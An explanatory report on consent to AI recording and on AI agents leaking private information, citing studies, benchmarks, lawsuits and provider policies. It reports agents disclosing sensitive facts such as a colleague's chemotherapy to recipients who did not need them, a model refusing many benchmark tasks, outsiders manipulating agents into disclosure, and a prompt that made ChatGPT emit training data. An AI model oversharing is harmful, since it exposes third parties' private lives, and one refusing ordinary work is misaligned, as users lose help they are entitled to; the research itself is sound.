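Ben could look for the answer in the provider's privacy policy. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford read the policies of six American chatbot developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and coded them with a scheme based mainly on California privacy law. They found that the policies often lacked essential information, and wrote only that all six companies "appear" to train on users' chats by default. If specialists can't be sure after studying the policies, Ana is unlikely to do better in the minute before a call, even though the policies are addressed to people like her.

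The length of privacy policies is another obstacle to informed consent. In *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 49 apps that control devices such as cameras and door locks, and calculated that an adult would need 52 to 71 minutes to read the average policy. Every app asked new users to accept its policy when they registered, and few people can have read it in full first.

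He and colleagues also went through the apps on iPhones, looking for anything that would help people other than the account holder. No app notified non-users, asked for their consent or let them delete their data directly. Nineteen of the policies covered sharing devices or data with others, usually members of the household, but the account holder still controlled the settings. The researchers found nothing for visitors or neighbours in any policy or on any screen, although 36 of the apps could operate cameras. Visitors still have rights under China's data protection law, which covers anyone the data identifies.

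*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) graded the policies of 20 brands of video doorbells and security cameras. Brands that sell in Europe and the United States did slightly better.

| Does the policy... | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| describe what data the device collects? | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| give the owner control over their own data? | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| acknowledge that the device captures other people? | 11 | 5 | 4 |
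| offer those people a practical way to find out and object? | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Policies that mention visitors often make the owner responsible for them. Netatmo's requires owners to tell visitors about the cameras, and EZVIZ's has users guarantee that other people have approved the sharing of their information. Providers of AI notetakers use much the same clause. A policy shows only what a company has written, so a camera could give visitors more warning than its policy suggests. The evidence from He and colleagues is stronger on this point because they also checked the apps.

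### What bystanders notice and want

People don't read a privacy policy before walking past a stranger in smart glasses, so notice depends on the device itself. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in mainland China about camera glasses. They asked 293 of them to imagine being near someone who was recording, and the other 232, who were current or potential wearers, to imagine doing the recording. Both groups considered six settings, including a street, a hospital and a gym. The researchers call everyone near the wearer a bystander, even a colleague in a meeting.

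Only 41.3% of the bystanders thought the recording light was sufficient. Common complaints were that it was too small, invisible in bright surroundings, easy to cover and meaningless to people who didn't know the glasses. Of the possible additions, bystanders most often chose a sound (71.7%). They disagreed most with wearers about spoken notice, which 59.7% of wearers but only 34.5% of bystanders favoured, possibly because wearers feel they have done their duty once they announce the recording, while bystanders then have to object in person.

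On average, wearers rated recording as reasonable in all six settings, even among strangers in a gym, where bystanders worried most. Bystanders wanted to be asked beforehand more than wearers were willing to ask. Wearers who knew the glasses well were less concerned about privacy, but bystanders who knew them well were not. This is a problem for companies that rely on wearers to notify bystanders, because the people who use the glasses most may see the least need to ask.

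More than 80% of the participants had degrees, and all of them predicted how they would react to imagined situations. Before answering, they saw photographs showing where the light was and an explanation of what it meant. Strangers on the street get neither, so they probably notice the light less often. The survey measured opinions of the light, not how many people notice it, which would require a test in real surroundings.

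Microphones make consent harder still, because they can pick up people too far away to see any signal. Liu and colleagues describe *Fairhurst v. Woodard*, a 2021 English case about a neighbour's Ring cameras, which could capture speech up to 20 metres away. The judge found that range excessive, even though the neighbour had installed the cameras for security.

### Whether an employee can refuse

Ben may know about the recording and understand it, but be afraid to object. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 35% of bystanders said they would passively accept recording in a professional setting, compared with 10 to 15% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that workplace dynamics discourage resistance. That is plausible, but people may also find it more reasonable to record a meeting than a workout. The answers don't distinguish employees who were happy to be recorded from those who were afraid to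 say no.

Two other surveys also don't show whether employees who are uncomfortable with AI notes or recording would tell a manager. In a survey of 1,000 full-time professionals by Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software, 15% said they felt uncomfortable in meetings where someone used AI notes. In *AutoMeet*, the automotive trial, 12 people gave protecting personal or confidential information as a reason against recording, four described a general discomfort and four feared that someone would misuse the recordings.

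KEYT's survey suggests that people are more willing to resist. Only 14.2% said they would do nothing if a company repeatedly recorded them without consent, and 29% said they would consult a lawyer or join a class action. However, the law firm that paid for the survey would benefit from such clients, and giving that answer in an anonymous questionnaire is much easier than complaining about one's own manager.

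*Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), the most direct attempt to study this pressure, reports on six focus groups with 15 people, including managers, software developers and union organisers. Participants saw a consent screen for Amellio, an imaginary tool that would monitor employees' wellbeing, and then an improved screen. They also discussed letting employees question their manager and an Amellio developer before deciding whether to consent. Participants thought that power relations at work could make employees' consent "meaningless", and wanted changes to company policy as well as to the software. The study is small and concerns a different product, but the employer's power over employees doesn't depend on what the software records.

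The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent also conclude that employees can seldom consent freely to their employer's use of their data. They make an exception when refusal has no bad consequences. In their example, a film crew is due to film in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear in the background get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends. Ben would have a similar choice if the meeting could go ahead with handwritten notes and nobody resented him for it afterwards. If he can avoid the notetaker only by missing the meeting, he can hardly consent freely.

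### Changing one's mind

Fortune (2026) reports that AI assistants sometimes stay on a call after some employees leave, record the gossip of those who remain, and email the transcript to the whole team. The employees who stayed may well have agreed to a recording of the meeting, but they are unlikely to have agreed to a recording of the conversation afterwards.

If Ben leaves in protest, everything he has already said stays in the file, and he won't hear what his colleagues say about him next. A working right to withdraw would have to let him stop the software or remove his earlier remarks, but most notetakers give those controls to the user.

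### Patients and AI scribes

Medicine is the most demanding test of consent to AI recording because doctors already have to obtain informed consent for treatment. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, a 2025 study of AI scribes, lists the core elements of consent as disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation. Of the 103 patients in the study, 81.6% were willing to consent after a short explanation, but only 55.3% were willing when given details about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved.

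So roughly a quarter of these patients would have agreed only because they knew less. The sample is small, and a list of details may make people more wary than the risks justify. Still, a clinic that gives the short explanation can't assume that everyone who agrees would still agree if they knew the details. The result also suggests that some patients care about those details.

*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study based on observation and interviews, found that many physicians struggled to answer patients' questions about where their data went, who could see it and what a breach would mean. Some patients may ask to turn the scribe off partway through a visit, or hesitate before discussing mental or sexual health. The researchers suggest treating consent as a continuing negotiation, with a visible pause control in the room. This is easier in a clinic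 than on Ana's call, because the person operating the scribe sits opposite the patient and has a professional duty to them.

Clinics can also confirm consent with everyone in the room before recording, as clinicians did in a pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*. That would cover a husband who came to the appointment, but not the patient's absent mother, whose breast cancer the doctor needs to know about.

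A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out that some hospital inpatients probably lack the capacity to consent, for instance because of dementia or delirium. A hospital that wants to use an AI scribe for these patients needs another justification, such as a clear benefit to their care, and that justification is unlikely to cover training a company's models.

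In a proposed class action filed in San Diego in November 2025, Jose Saucedo alleges that Sharp HealthCare used Abridge, an AI scribe, to record his appointment that July without asking him. He says he found out from his medical notes, which stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented. If he is right, an audit of the notes would have wrongly counted him as having consented. His allegations show why such a note is weak evidence that anyone discussed consent with the patient.

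### Recordings that nobody chose

Sometimes even the user hasn't agreed to be recorded. Voice assistants use software on the device to continually compare nearby sounds with a wake phrase such as "Hey Siri", and they start recording when the match is close enough. Ordinary speech can trigger a recording by mistake. Requiring a closer match would prevent some of these mistakes but make the device miss more real commands, so some accidental recordings are a predictable result of the design. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played television programmes to smart speakers and counted an average of about one accidental activation an hour.

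In a settlement filed at the end of 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million over claims that Siri had recorded private conversations in this way. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and because they settled, no court decided whether the recordings were unlawful. The Siri settlement offered owners up to $20 per device, but a guest whose voice an owner's phone had picked up had no claim to that money.

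The latest dispute concerns Meta's glasses. According to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026), a user reported in October that three pairs had saved recordings and transcripts of conversations with other people, although nobody had said "Hey Meta" and the setting for responding without the phrase was off. The problem appeared after a software update. Meta told the press, "This issue has been resolved", and added that people could review and delete their voice logs. TechRadar's *Meta says it has fixed an issue* notes that the company didn't explain what had gone wrong.

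*Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) summarises the complaint in *Subia v. Meta Platforms*, which a California man filed on October 19. He alleges that his Meta glasses captured conversations with family, friends, doctors and financial institutions without the wake phrase. The complaint quotes a Meta help page stating that trained reviewers may process stored voice recordings to improve the company's products. As of late November Meta had not responded in court, and the allegations remain unproven.

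The plaintiff wants to represent Californians who bought the glasses, which leaves out the friends and doctors they were talking to. Meta's reply also leaves them out, because only the wearer can open the log and delete a recording. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports on another lawsuit over the glasses, in which dozens of consumers accuse Meta of secretly storing private videos to train AI models and have added claims for bystanders who never agreed to any recording.

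### Whether better design could repair consent

A defender of consent can reply that most of this evidence concerns bad notices, and that companies could write better ones. For example, Google Workspace's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026) describes a Google Meet feature that requires participants on supported devices to actively agree before automatic notes, recording or transcription begin, so joining a call would no longer count as consent. But the feature is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on, so Ben would see the prompt only if the organisation running the meeting chose to enable it. Google paused the rollout on June 17, 2026, to improve the feature.

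The reply is most convincing about whether consent can be informed. People can learn from a sound or prompt that a recording has started, and the patients' answers suggest that a fuller explanation changes real decisions. The reply is less convincing about whether consent can be freely given. In a second study, Wang and colleagues asked 10 pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer, to evaluate 12 privacy technologies for glasses. They concluded that consent tools give bystanders more power only by making them do the work, such as wearing a marker or making a gesture to refuse.

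An experiment could test whether design relieves pressure as well as ignorance. Researchers would recruit several companies and randomly assign their regular meetings to one of three arrangements:

- A banner announces the notetaker, and the meeting goes ahead.
- Everyone reads a short explanation of who will store and use the recording, then answers yes or no, and the organiser sees each answer.
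- Everyone reads the same explanation and answers secretly. A single no keeps the notetaker off, and nobody learns who gave it.

Afterwards, the researchers would ask participants in confidence whether they had wanted the recording, and test what they remembered about its use. They would also compare meetings run by managers with meetings among equals.

The important measure is how many employees privately object to recording but don't refuse it. Suppose 30 out of 100 object. If five refuse when the organiser can see their answers and 25 refuse when their answers are secret, pressure was the main problem, and better design can relieve much of it. If only five refuse either way, employees may not trust the secrecy or may not want to deprive their colleagues of notes, and a better consent screen is unlikely to help.

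A refusal could not be kept secret in a meeting of two, because Ana would know that Ben had refused. Companies that volunteered for the experiment would probably also tolerate refusals more than most, so a good result might not carry over to an employer that punishes people for refusing.

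## Whether AI agents pass on only what they should

Even if everyone on a call freely agrees to a notetaker, Ana's personal agent may later send what they said to someone who wasn't there. The agent can disclose too much without any attacker or security fault, by including a true detail in a message to the wrong person.

### How rescheduling a meeting can reveal an illness

Suppose Carla is due to present to a client, Dev, on Thursday. Ana tells her agent to move the meeting to next week and explain the change. The agent opens Ana's calendar and finds the entry "Carla, chemo" next to the meeting. It searches her mail for Dev's address and finds Carla's sick note. It also has a memory stored in an earlier session that Ben is taking over Carla's clients. All of this goes into the model's context, the text it works from when it writes. The agent then emails Dev: "Carla is having chemotherapy,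 so Ben will present instead. Would Tuesday suit you?"

The email does what Ana asked and is accurate, but Dev only needed the new date and Ben's name. Restricting the agent's access wouldn't easily have prevented the mistake, because the agent needed the calendar to move the meeting.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) describes three ways in which agents that operate a user's apps disclose too much. The agents may share items that appear next to the relevant one on the screen, respond to a vague request by sending everything, or send one recipient something that would suit another. Ana's request could lead to all three mistakes, because the chemotherapy entry is next to the meeting, she didn't say how much to explain, and the same email might have been reasonable if sent to the human resources department.

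The way companies train models may contribute to oversharing. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies reward models for being helpful, and that a model can earn this reward by sharing everything it has. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives this idea some support, reporting that extra training for helpfulness can make a model bring up stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

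### How researchers score a leak

Researchers study the problem with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In Goel and Gurevych's benchmark, each scenario specifies the contents of the user's apps, a request and a recipient. It also lists the facts the message must include and the facts it must leave out, but the agent sees neither list. A message is useful if it contains everything on the first list, and it leaks if it contains anything on the second. Three possible responses to Ana's request show why both scores are needed.

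| The agent's response | Useful? | Leak? |
|---|---|---|
| "Carla is having chemotherapy, so Ben will present instead. Would Tuesday suit you?" | Yes | Yes |
| "Ben will present instead of Carla. Would Tuesday suit you?" | Yes | No |
| The agent declines to write to Dev | No | No |

Because an agent that refused every task would never leak, Goel and Gurevych also calculate the leakage rate among attempted tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

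Researchers usually have too many messages to check by hand, so they have another language model judge them. In an example from *HEAMS* (2026), the secret is that a client, Emily, is in therapy that uses two named methods. An email tells someone called Sarah that Emily has been practising mindfulness and feels more grounded. The judge splits the secret into parts and must report a leak if the email reveals any of them. The judge in *CIMemories* reports a leak only if the message explicitly states the whole fact. If Ana's agent wrote that Carla was "unwell", the *HEAMS* judge might report a leak, but the *CIMemories* judge would not. Percentages from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

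Small risks also add up. If an agent has a 5% chance of mentioning the diagnosis in each email, independent of the others, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 emails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### What the tests have found

ConfAIde (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023), one of the first such benchmarks, found that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. PrivacyLens (2024) moved from asking models questions to testing their actions, such as sending a message. According to MuPPET (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026), both benchmarks showed that a model can know a privacy norm and still break it. AgentDAM (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude as they carried out tasks on websites, and found that they were prone to using sensitive information the task didn't require.

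*CIMemories* tested what happens when an assistant remembers a lot about its user. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented 10 people with an average of 147 personal details each, such as a salary or a diagnosis, and had models write messages on their behalf to recipients such as landlords and doctors. They counted how many details each model revealed at least once to someone who should not have received them.

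With five attempts at each task, GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of these details, GPT-4o 14.8% and Qwen-3 32B 69.1%. GPT-4o revealed less partly because it wrote less, and it conveyed only 43.9% of the facts that recipients needed. With a single attempt, GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. In one example, a message to a landlord about a lease mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended.

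The models usually picked the right subject but included too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed and 14.3% of those it didn't. A later paper, *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), reports that the released data lacks many of the labels marking what a model may share, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in June 2026. On average, the agents leaked information in 67.9% of the scenarios, and 12 agents leaked in more than half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of both usefulness (96.6%) and leakage (98.3%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in only 13.7% of scenarios and still completed 81.2% of the tasks, so an agent can be useful without leaking often. But Opus did worse when it had to operate the apps itself, leaking in 6 of the 14 runs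 in which it produced a message or other output.

These rates overstate the everyday risk because Goel and Gurevych used software to search for ordinary-looking requests that made other models leak, then kept the most successful requests. They warn against reading the rates as estimates of everyday risk. The ranking of the agents is more informative than the percentages.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models as shared workplace assistants. Its 265 scenarios include tasks such as assigning work and deciding whether a patient can go home. When one agent could see everything and had strict instructions to protect privacy, GPT-6 Astra included 19.3% of the facts it should have left out, and Claude Fable 5.1 included 40.3%. Gupta and colleagues counted a fact if it appeared in any of three runs, even if it appeared only while the agent was gathering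 information for the decision, so some of these facts might never have reached a recipient.

In their tests, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical reason for someone's absence. So an agent rescheduling Carla's presentation would probably leave out her divorce but might well mention her chemotherapy.

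Newer models have replaced all those tested in *CIMemories* and the earlier benchmarks, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are also out of date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have successors too, but they are close enough to current models for the *PiSAs* results to remain relevant. Progress has been uneven. Kimi K3 passed on 36.5% of the facts it should have left out, compared with 49.5% for its predecessor K2.5, while two generations of Qwen scored about the same.

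*FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested a commercial product, Google's Gemini, by having it send emails. Gemini put stored personal details that nobody had mentioned in the conversation into messages to third parties 31.9% of the time. It revealed 59 of the details tested (71%) at least once, including an emergency procedure after a miscarriage, an immigration status and the names of relatives. This test is closer to real use than one set in an invented office, but it was a small demonstration and the researchers set the tasks.

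Most of these tests check whether an agent repeats a fact it has seen, but an agent could also infer one. Chen and colleagues describe research on agents that combine scattered details from someone's messages, emails and calendar to draw sensitive conclusions about other people. An agent might infer that Carla is having chemo from weekly gaps in her diary and a message about hospital parking, even if nobody had written the word "chemo".

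### Group chats

A message to a group has to be suitable for every member. If Ana's agent has access to five private facts and writes to ten people, there are 50 combinations of fact and recipient, and revealing even one fact to one person who shouldn't have it is a leak.

Ruzzetti and colleagues tested this with 562 invented workplace chats among teams of 20. The model spoke for one member and had notes about that person's earlier conversations, which mixed private matters with practical constraints. Each chat ended with a colleague's question that the model could answer without revealing anything private. For example, it could leave out someone's illness and say only that they couldn't take on extra work.

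To isolate the effect of a group audience, the researchers gave each model the same material twice. They told it once that only the questioner would see the reply, and once that the whole group would. Both times, they also specified who should not learn the sensitive information.

| Model | Leaks in private replies | Leaks in group replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
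| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

All but one of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked more in a group. None of the seven is current, but the comparison is still informative because only the audience changed. Without the warning about who should not be told, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of the group chats.

The researchers also asked the models simpler questions, such as who was in the chat and who already knew the secret. The small Llama models often got the participants wrong. The stronger models more often answered all the questions correctly but still leaked the secret, so explaining the situation to them more clearly may not be enough to prevent leaks.

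The small models' results are a problem for on-device processing, which depends on such models. If Ana's agent ran on her device, it might keep Carla's illness from the provider but be more likely to tell a client about it. The evidence from *MuPPET* suggests that a company that chooses a local model for privacy should also test what the model writes to other people.

*Loose Lips* (2026) found that agents talking to other agents leaked more as the number of rounds increased. *MAGPIE* (2025) reported that agents in group negotiations leaked private information even when nobody asked for it. GPT-4o did this in 16% of cases and a Llama model in 28.8%.

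### Shared memory and deletion

If Ana's whole team uses one assistant with a common memory, the assistant has to track who may see each fact and stop revealing a fact when someone asks it to forget it.

*GateMem* (2026) tests both abilities in invented hospitals, offices, schools and households, averaging about 13 people each. A relative might be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results. Some participants ask the assistant to delete something, and others later try to get it back. In the office setting, the assistant using GPT-5.4 with the full history in its context correctly answered 89.6% of legitimate questions, but mishandled 33.9% of requests from people who weren't entitled to the information.

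Deletion worked better, but its reliability depended on how the system stored its memories. Across the four settings and seven memory designs, GPT-5.4 failed between 2.3% and 37.2% of the deletion tests. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed 64.9% of them in the office setting, even with the full history. In some failures, the assistant wouldn't repeat a deleted detail but would confirm a correct guess when asked a yes-or-no question. For example, if Ben had asked the assistant to delete his remark about Carla, a colleague could ask whether it had been about cancer, and the assistant might say yes.

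*GateMem* measures only what the assistant reveals. A system could pass every deletion test and still store the remark on a server, where a court or a hacker could obtain it.

Gupta and colleagues found that shared memory can also cause leaks that don't appear in messages between agents. They gave each person a separate agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, then added a shared memory alongside the private ones. With strict privacy instructions, the share of unsuitable facts in messages between agents fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, so an employer that checked only the messages would have concluded that privacy had improved. But the agents were sending fewer messages because they could look things up in the shared memory. When that memory was included, the share of facts exposed to someone who shouldn't have had access rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the instructions.

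### What reduces leakage, and at what cost

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. Goel and Gurevych told agents to write down who the recipient was and what was appropriate for that person before drafting the message. Ruzzetti and colleagues tried both a strict warning to protect privacy and PrivacyChecker, which breaks the decision about what to share into steps. Gupta and colleagues used a version of PrivacyChecker to filter what an agent had gathered. Goel and Gurevych also tried removing private material from finished drafts with a separate model that was not given the task.

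| Remedy | Tested by | Model | Leakage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient first | Goel and Gurevych | Average of three | 51.7% → 16.2% | 63.2% → 86.3% |
| Strict privacy warning | Ruzzetti and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 49.0% → 9.3% | 82.0% → 65.8% |
| Step-by-step check | Ruzzetti and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 49.0% → 12.9% | 82.0% → 71.9% |
| Filter on gathered facts | Gupta and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% → 6% | 97.0% → 77.9% |
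| Filter on finished drafts | Goel and Gurevych | Average of three | 37.7% → 10.2% | 63.3% → 22.5% |

Each study defines leakage and usefulness in its own way, so the changes within a row mean more than the differences between rows. Usefulness rose only in the first row. Naming the recipient may help an agent work out what to include as well as what to leave out, whereas a general warning mainly makes it say less. *CIMemories* also found that GPT-5 became less useful when given more cautious instructions. But one of Goel and Gurevych's three models had refused many tasks at first, which left it a lot of room to improve, and nobody has shown that the gain in usefulness would hold in ordinary use.

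Instructions alone are not enough to stop agents from passing on facts they should leave out. The *PiSAs* agents had strict instructions and still passed on between 19.3% and 49.5% of such facts. Smaller models also benefit less from instructions. The strict warning reduced Qwen3 8B's leakage only from 69.2% to 58.5%.

The last row shows what happens when a filter has no information about a message's purpose. It might remove both Carla's illness and Ben's name from the email to Dev, leaving Dev with no idea whom to expect. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) instead proposes checking where information will go before the agent finishes planning.

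Another approach is to train a model on contextual norms. Gupta and colleagues tested one such model, which passed on 76.2% of the facts it should have left out, far more than the general models did. It has only about four billion parameters, so this is a poor test of the method. A fair comparison would measure a large model before and after the same training.

Research also conflicts on whether letting a model reason before it writes helps. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that reasoning reduced violations in a Qwen model, but *Loose Lips* found that reasoning models leaked more than other models. The first study scored single messages and the second scored conversations, which may explain the difference.

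Designers can also keep private details from the agent. When Gupta and colleagues gave each person a separate agent that saw only that person's information, the average share of unsuitable facts passed on fell from 36.8% to 19.0%, though the agents missed more of what they needed. Giving agents a cleaned-up version of a fact, with a note marking what was private, also helped substantially. Ana could similarly write "Carla unavailable" in her calendar instead of "Carla, chemo". However, somebody has to know in advance which details are private, and Ana can't rewrite years of other people's emails.

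The agent could also show Ana the email before sending it. Chen and colleagues list extra approval for consequential actions among the safeguards researchers have built, but say that studies still need to measure the delay and effort it causes. None of the benchmarks in the table tested how many leaks this review would catch. Ana would probably notice the word "chemotherapy" in the first draft she read, but might read the fiftieth less carefully. Ana's approval also doesn't mean that Carla has agreed, and Ana may not know that Carla wanted the illness kept from clients.

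All these remedies assume that everyone involved is honest, and *GapLeak* (2026) shows that outsiders can manipulate agents into disclosing more.

### What field evidence would add

In these tests, a leak is a disclosure that breaks a norm chosen by someone other than the person whose information is shared. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 chose the norms while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed, which leaves out an average of about 56 of each person's 147 details for each task. Real people would be most likely to disagree about the excluded cases. *MuPPET* counts any disclosure of the private topic as a leak, although some people are happy to tell their team that they are ill.

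Human checks help, but people may disagree with a test's judgments. Gupta and colleagues asked specialists to review the labels for their computing scenarios, and the specialists agreed with 86.5% of the labels on whether a fact suited the task and 80.6% of those on who could see it. In one of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, a user asks the agent to check a to-do list and message a colleague with what remains. Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 items, including the vet and the plumber. The judge counted this as a serious leak, though the user might say the agent had followed the instruction.

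These benchmarks also compare models with one another, not with people doing the same work. People overshare too, as Ben did when he told Ana about Carla's cancer. If Ana would have mentioned the cancer to Dev herself, the agent's email made nothing worse, though the agent may write many more emails than she would.

A field study could randomly assign volunteers' outgoing messages to be written by the volunteer, by the agent alone, or by the agent with the volunteer's approval. Reviewers would record how often the messages in each group included personal details that the recipient didn't need. The researchers would also ask the people discussed in the messages whether they minded. This would show how often agents leak personal details in ordinary use, whether they do so more than their users, and how much approval helps.

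The study would itself create a privacy problem, because the reviewers would read messages about people who hadn't volunteered. Asking Carla whether she minded an email about her illness would also tell her that her colleagues had been discussing it. Researchers could reduce the first problem by having volunteers mark their own messages on their own devices and report only the totals, but the results would then reflect the volunteers' norms rather than Carla's.

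## What providers, contractors and courts do with stored conversations

Ana can read the emails her agent sends to Dev, but she can't see what happens to the conversations a provider stores. Contractors have already listened to people's private moments, search engines have listed users' chats, and a federal court has made OpenAI hand 20 million chats to its opponents in a lawsuit. Other harms are still mostly fears, such as a model repeating Ben's remark about Carla to a stranger, or someone identifying the people in those 20 million chats.

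### Who trains on conversations by default

Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT to summarize the transcript of her call with Ben. Whether OpenAI may train on Ben's words depends on Ana's account. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off by default for business ones. Under terms announced by Anthropic (2025), anyone who wanted to keep using a personal Claude account after October 8, 2025 had to choose whether to let the company train on their new chats.

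The table also draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and on Barnes & Thornburg's account of the two notetakers.

| Service | Training on conversations | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | On unless the user turns it off | Deleted chats for up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons or if OpenAI has already separated them from the account |
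| ChatGPT, business accounts | Off unless the organisation agrees | Depends on the organisation's settings |
| Claude, personal accounts | Only if the user allows it | Deleted chats for up to 30 days, and de-identified training data for up to five years |
| Granola, free and business plans | On, with anonymised data, unless each user turns it off | Anything its trained models have already learned |
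| Otter | On, with data it describes as de-identified | Recordings it made before an employer revoked its access |

The opt-outs have exceptions. If Ana clicks thumbs up on ChatGPT's summary, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even though she has turned training off. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and ChatGPT's voice mode each have a separate setting for some of the material they handle. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its rules, and keeps the scores those systems assign for up to seven years.

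Many smaller products run on a large company's models. OpenAI has not trained on data from such products since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, so a notetaker's own maker may be the greater concern. Zoom also said in August 2023, after customers protested against its new terms, that it would not train AI models on their audio, video or chats. Google said in November 2025 that it did not train Gemini on the contents of Gmail.

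Ben controls none of these settings. If he learned of the transcript and sent OpenAI a privacy request, the company would still have to find his words in Ana's account.

Providers have reasons to keep conversations. Users want to reread them, and abuse may come to light only after someone has deleted the evidence. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* also says that training on conversations makes the company's models more capable and safer. The first two reasons justify keeping Ana's chat history for as long as she wants it and keeping a deleted chat for a few weeks. Only the third justifies keeping Ben's words in a training set for five years, and Ben gets little in return.

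### Why deletion doesn't reach a trained model

During training, software measures how badly a model predicted each word of a text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ, x), where x is the text, L measures the error and η sets the size of the step. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so Ben's sentence influences every later adjustment. The model doesn't store a transcript as a file that someone can later remove, and nobody can simply subtract the sentence's influence at the end.

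Anthropic tells users that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models already trained or training runs under way. Granola also acknowledges in its privacy policy that it can't remove data from a finished model. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that a customer's contractual right to deletion may therefore be unenforceable in practice.

This matters most if the model can repeat what it learned. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could. When asked to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to produce passages from its training data, including a real person's contact details. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 such passages. The ones the researchers could confirm came from the public web, not from customers' chats, so the experiment shows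 that a model can leak its training data but not that private chats have leaked this way. Models memorise repeated text much more readily than text they have seen once. A single mention of Carla's treatment would probably not be reproduced word for word, but a client's phone number that comes up in hundreds of calls might be.

The only sure way to remove a text's influence is to train again without it, which is extremely expensive for a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed reducing that expense by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining the models' answers. If Ben's transcript is in one of 20 parts, the company retrains only that part's model. The saving shrinks quickly as deletion requests accumulate, because 20 requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 parts. The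 method also doesn't suit the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from all their data together.

Other researchers try to make a finished model forget unwanted text by training it a little more to get that text wrong. *TOFU* (2024), by Maini, Feng and colleagues, tested this with 200 invented authors, whose life stories could not have been in any earlier training data. None of the methods tested made the model behave as if it had never learned about them. A later paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a model's parameters, which companies often do to make it cheaper to run, can restore much of the knowledge that seemed forgotten. Before rounding, models put through certain unlearning methods kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After heavy rounding, they kept 83%, because unlearning had moved the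 parameters so little that rounding undid much of the change.

Regulators can demand the cruder remedy of deleting the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Such an order is easier to impose on a small app than on the provider of a model with hundreds of millions of users.

### People who listen and watch

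Companies improve speech recognition partly by having people listen to recordings and correct the software's transcripts. News reports in 2019 showed the public how common this was. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people around the world helping to review recordings from its Alexa assistant. The Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 recordings from Google's assistant and found 153 that the device had made by mistake, when nobody had said the wake phrase. A contractor told the Guardian that Siri's reviewers regularly heard medical appointments and couples having sex. Apple suspended the programme, apologised and made it opt-in.

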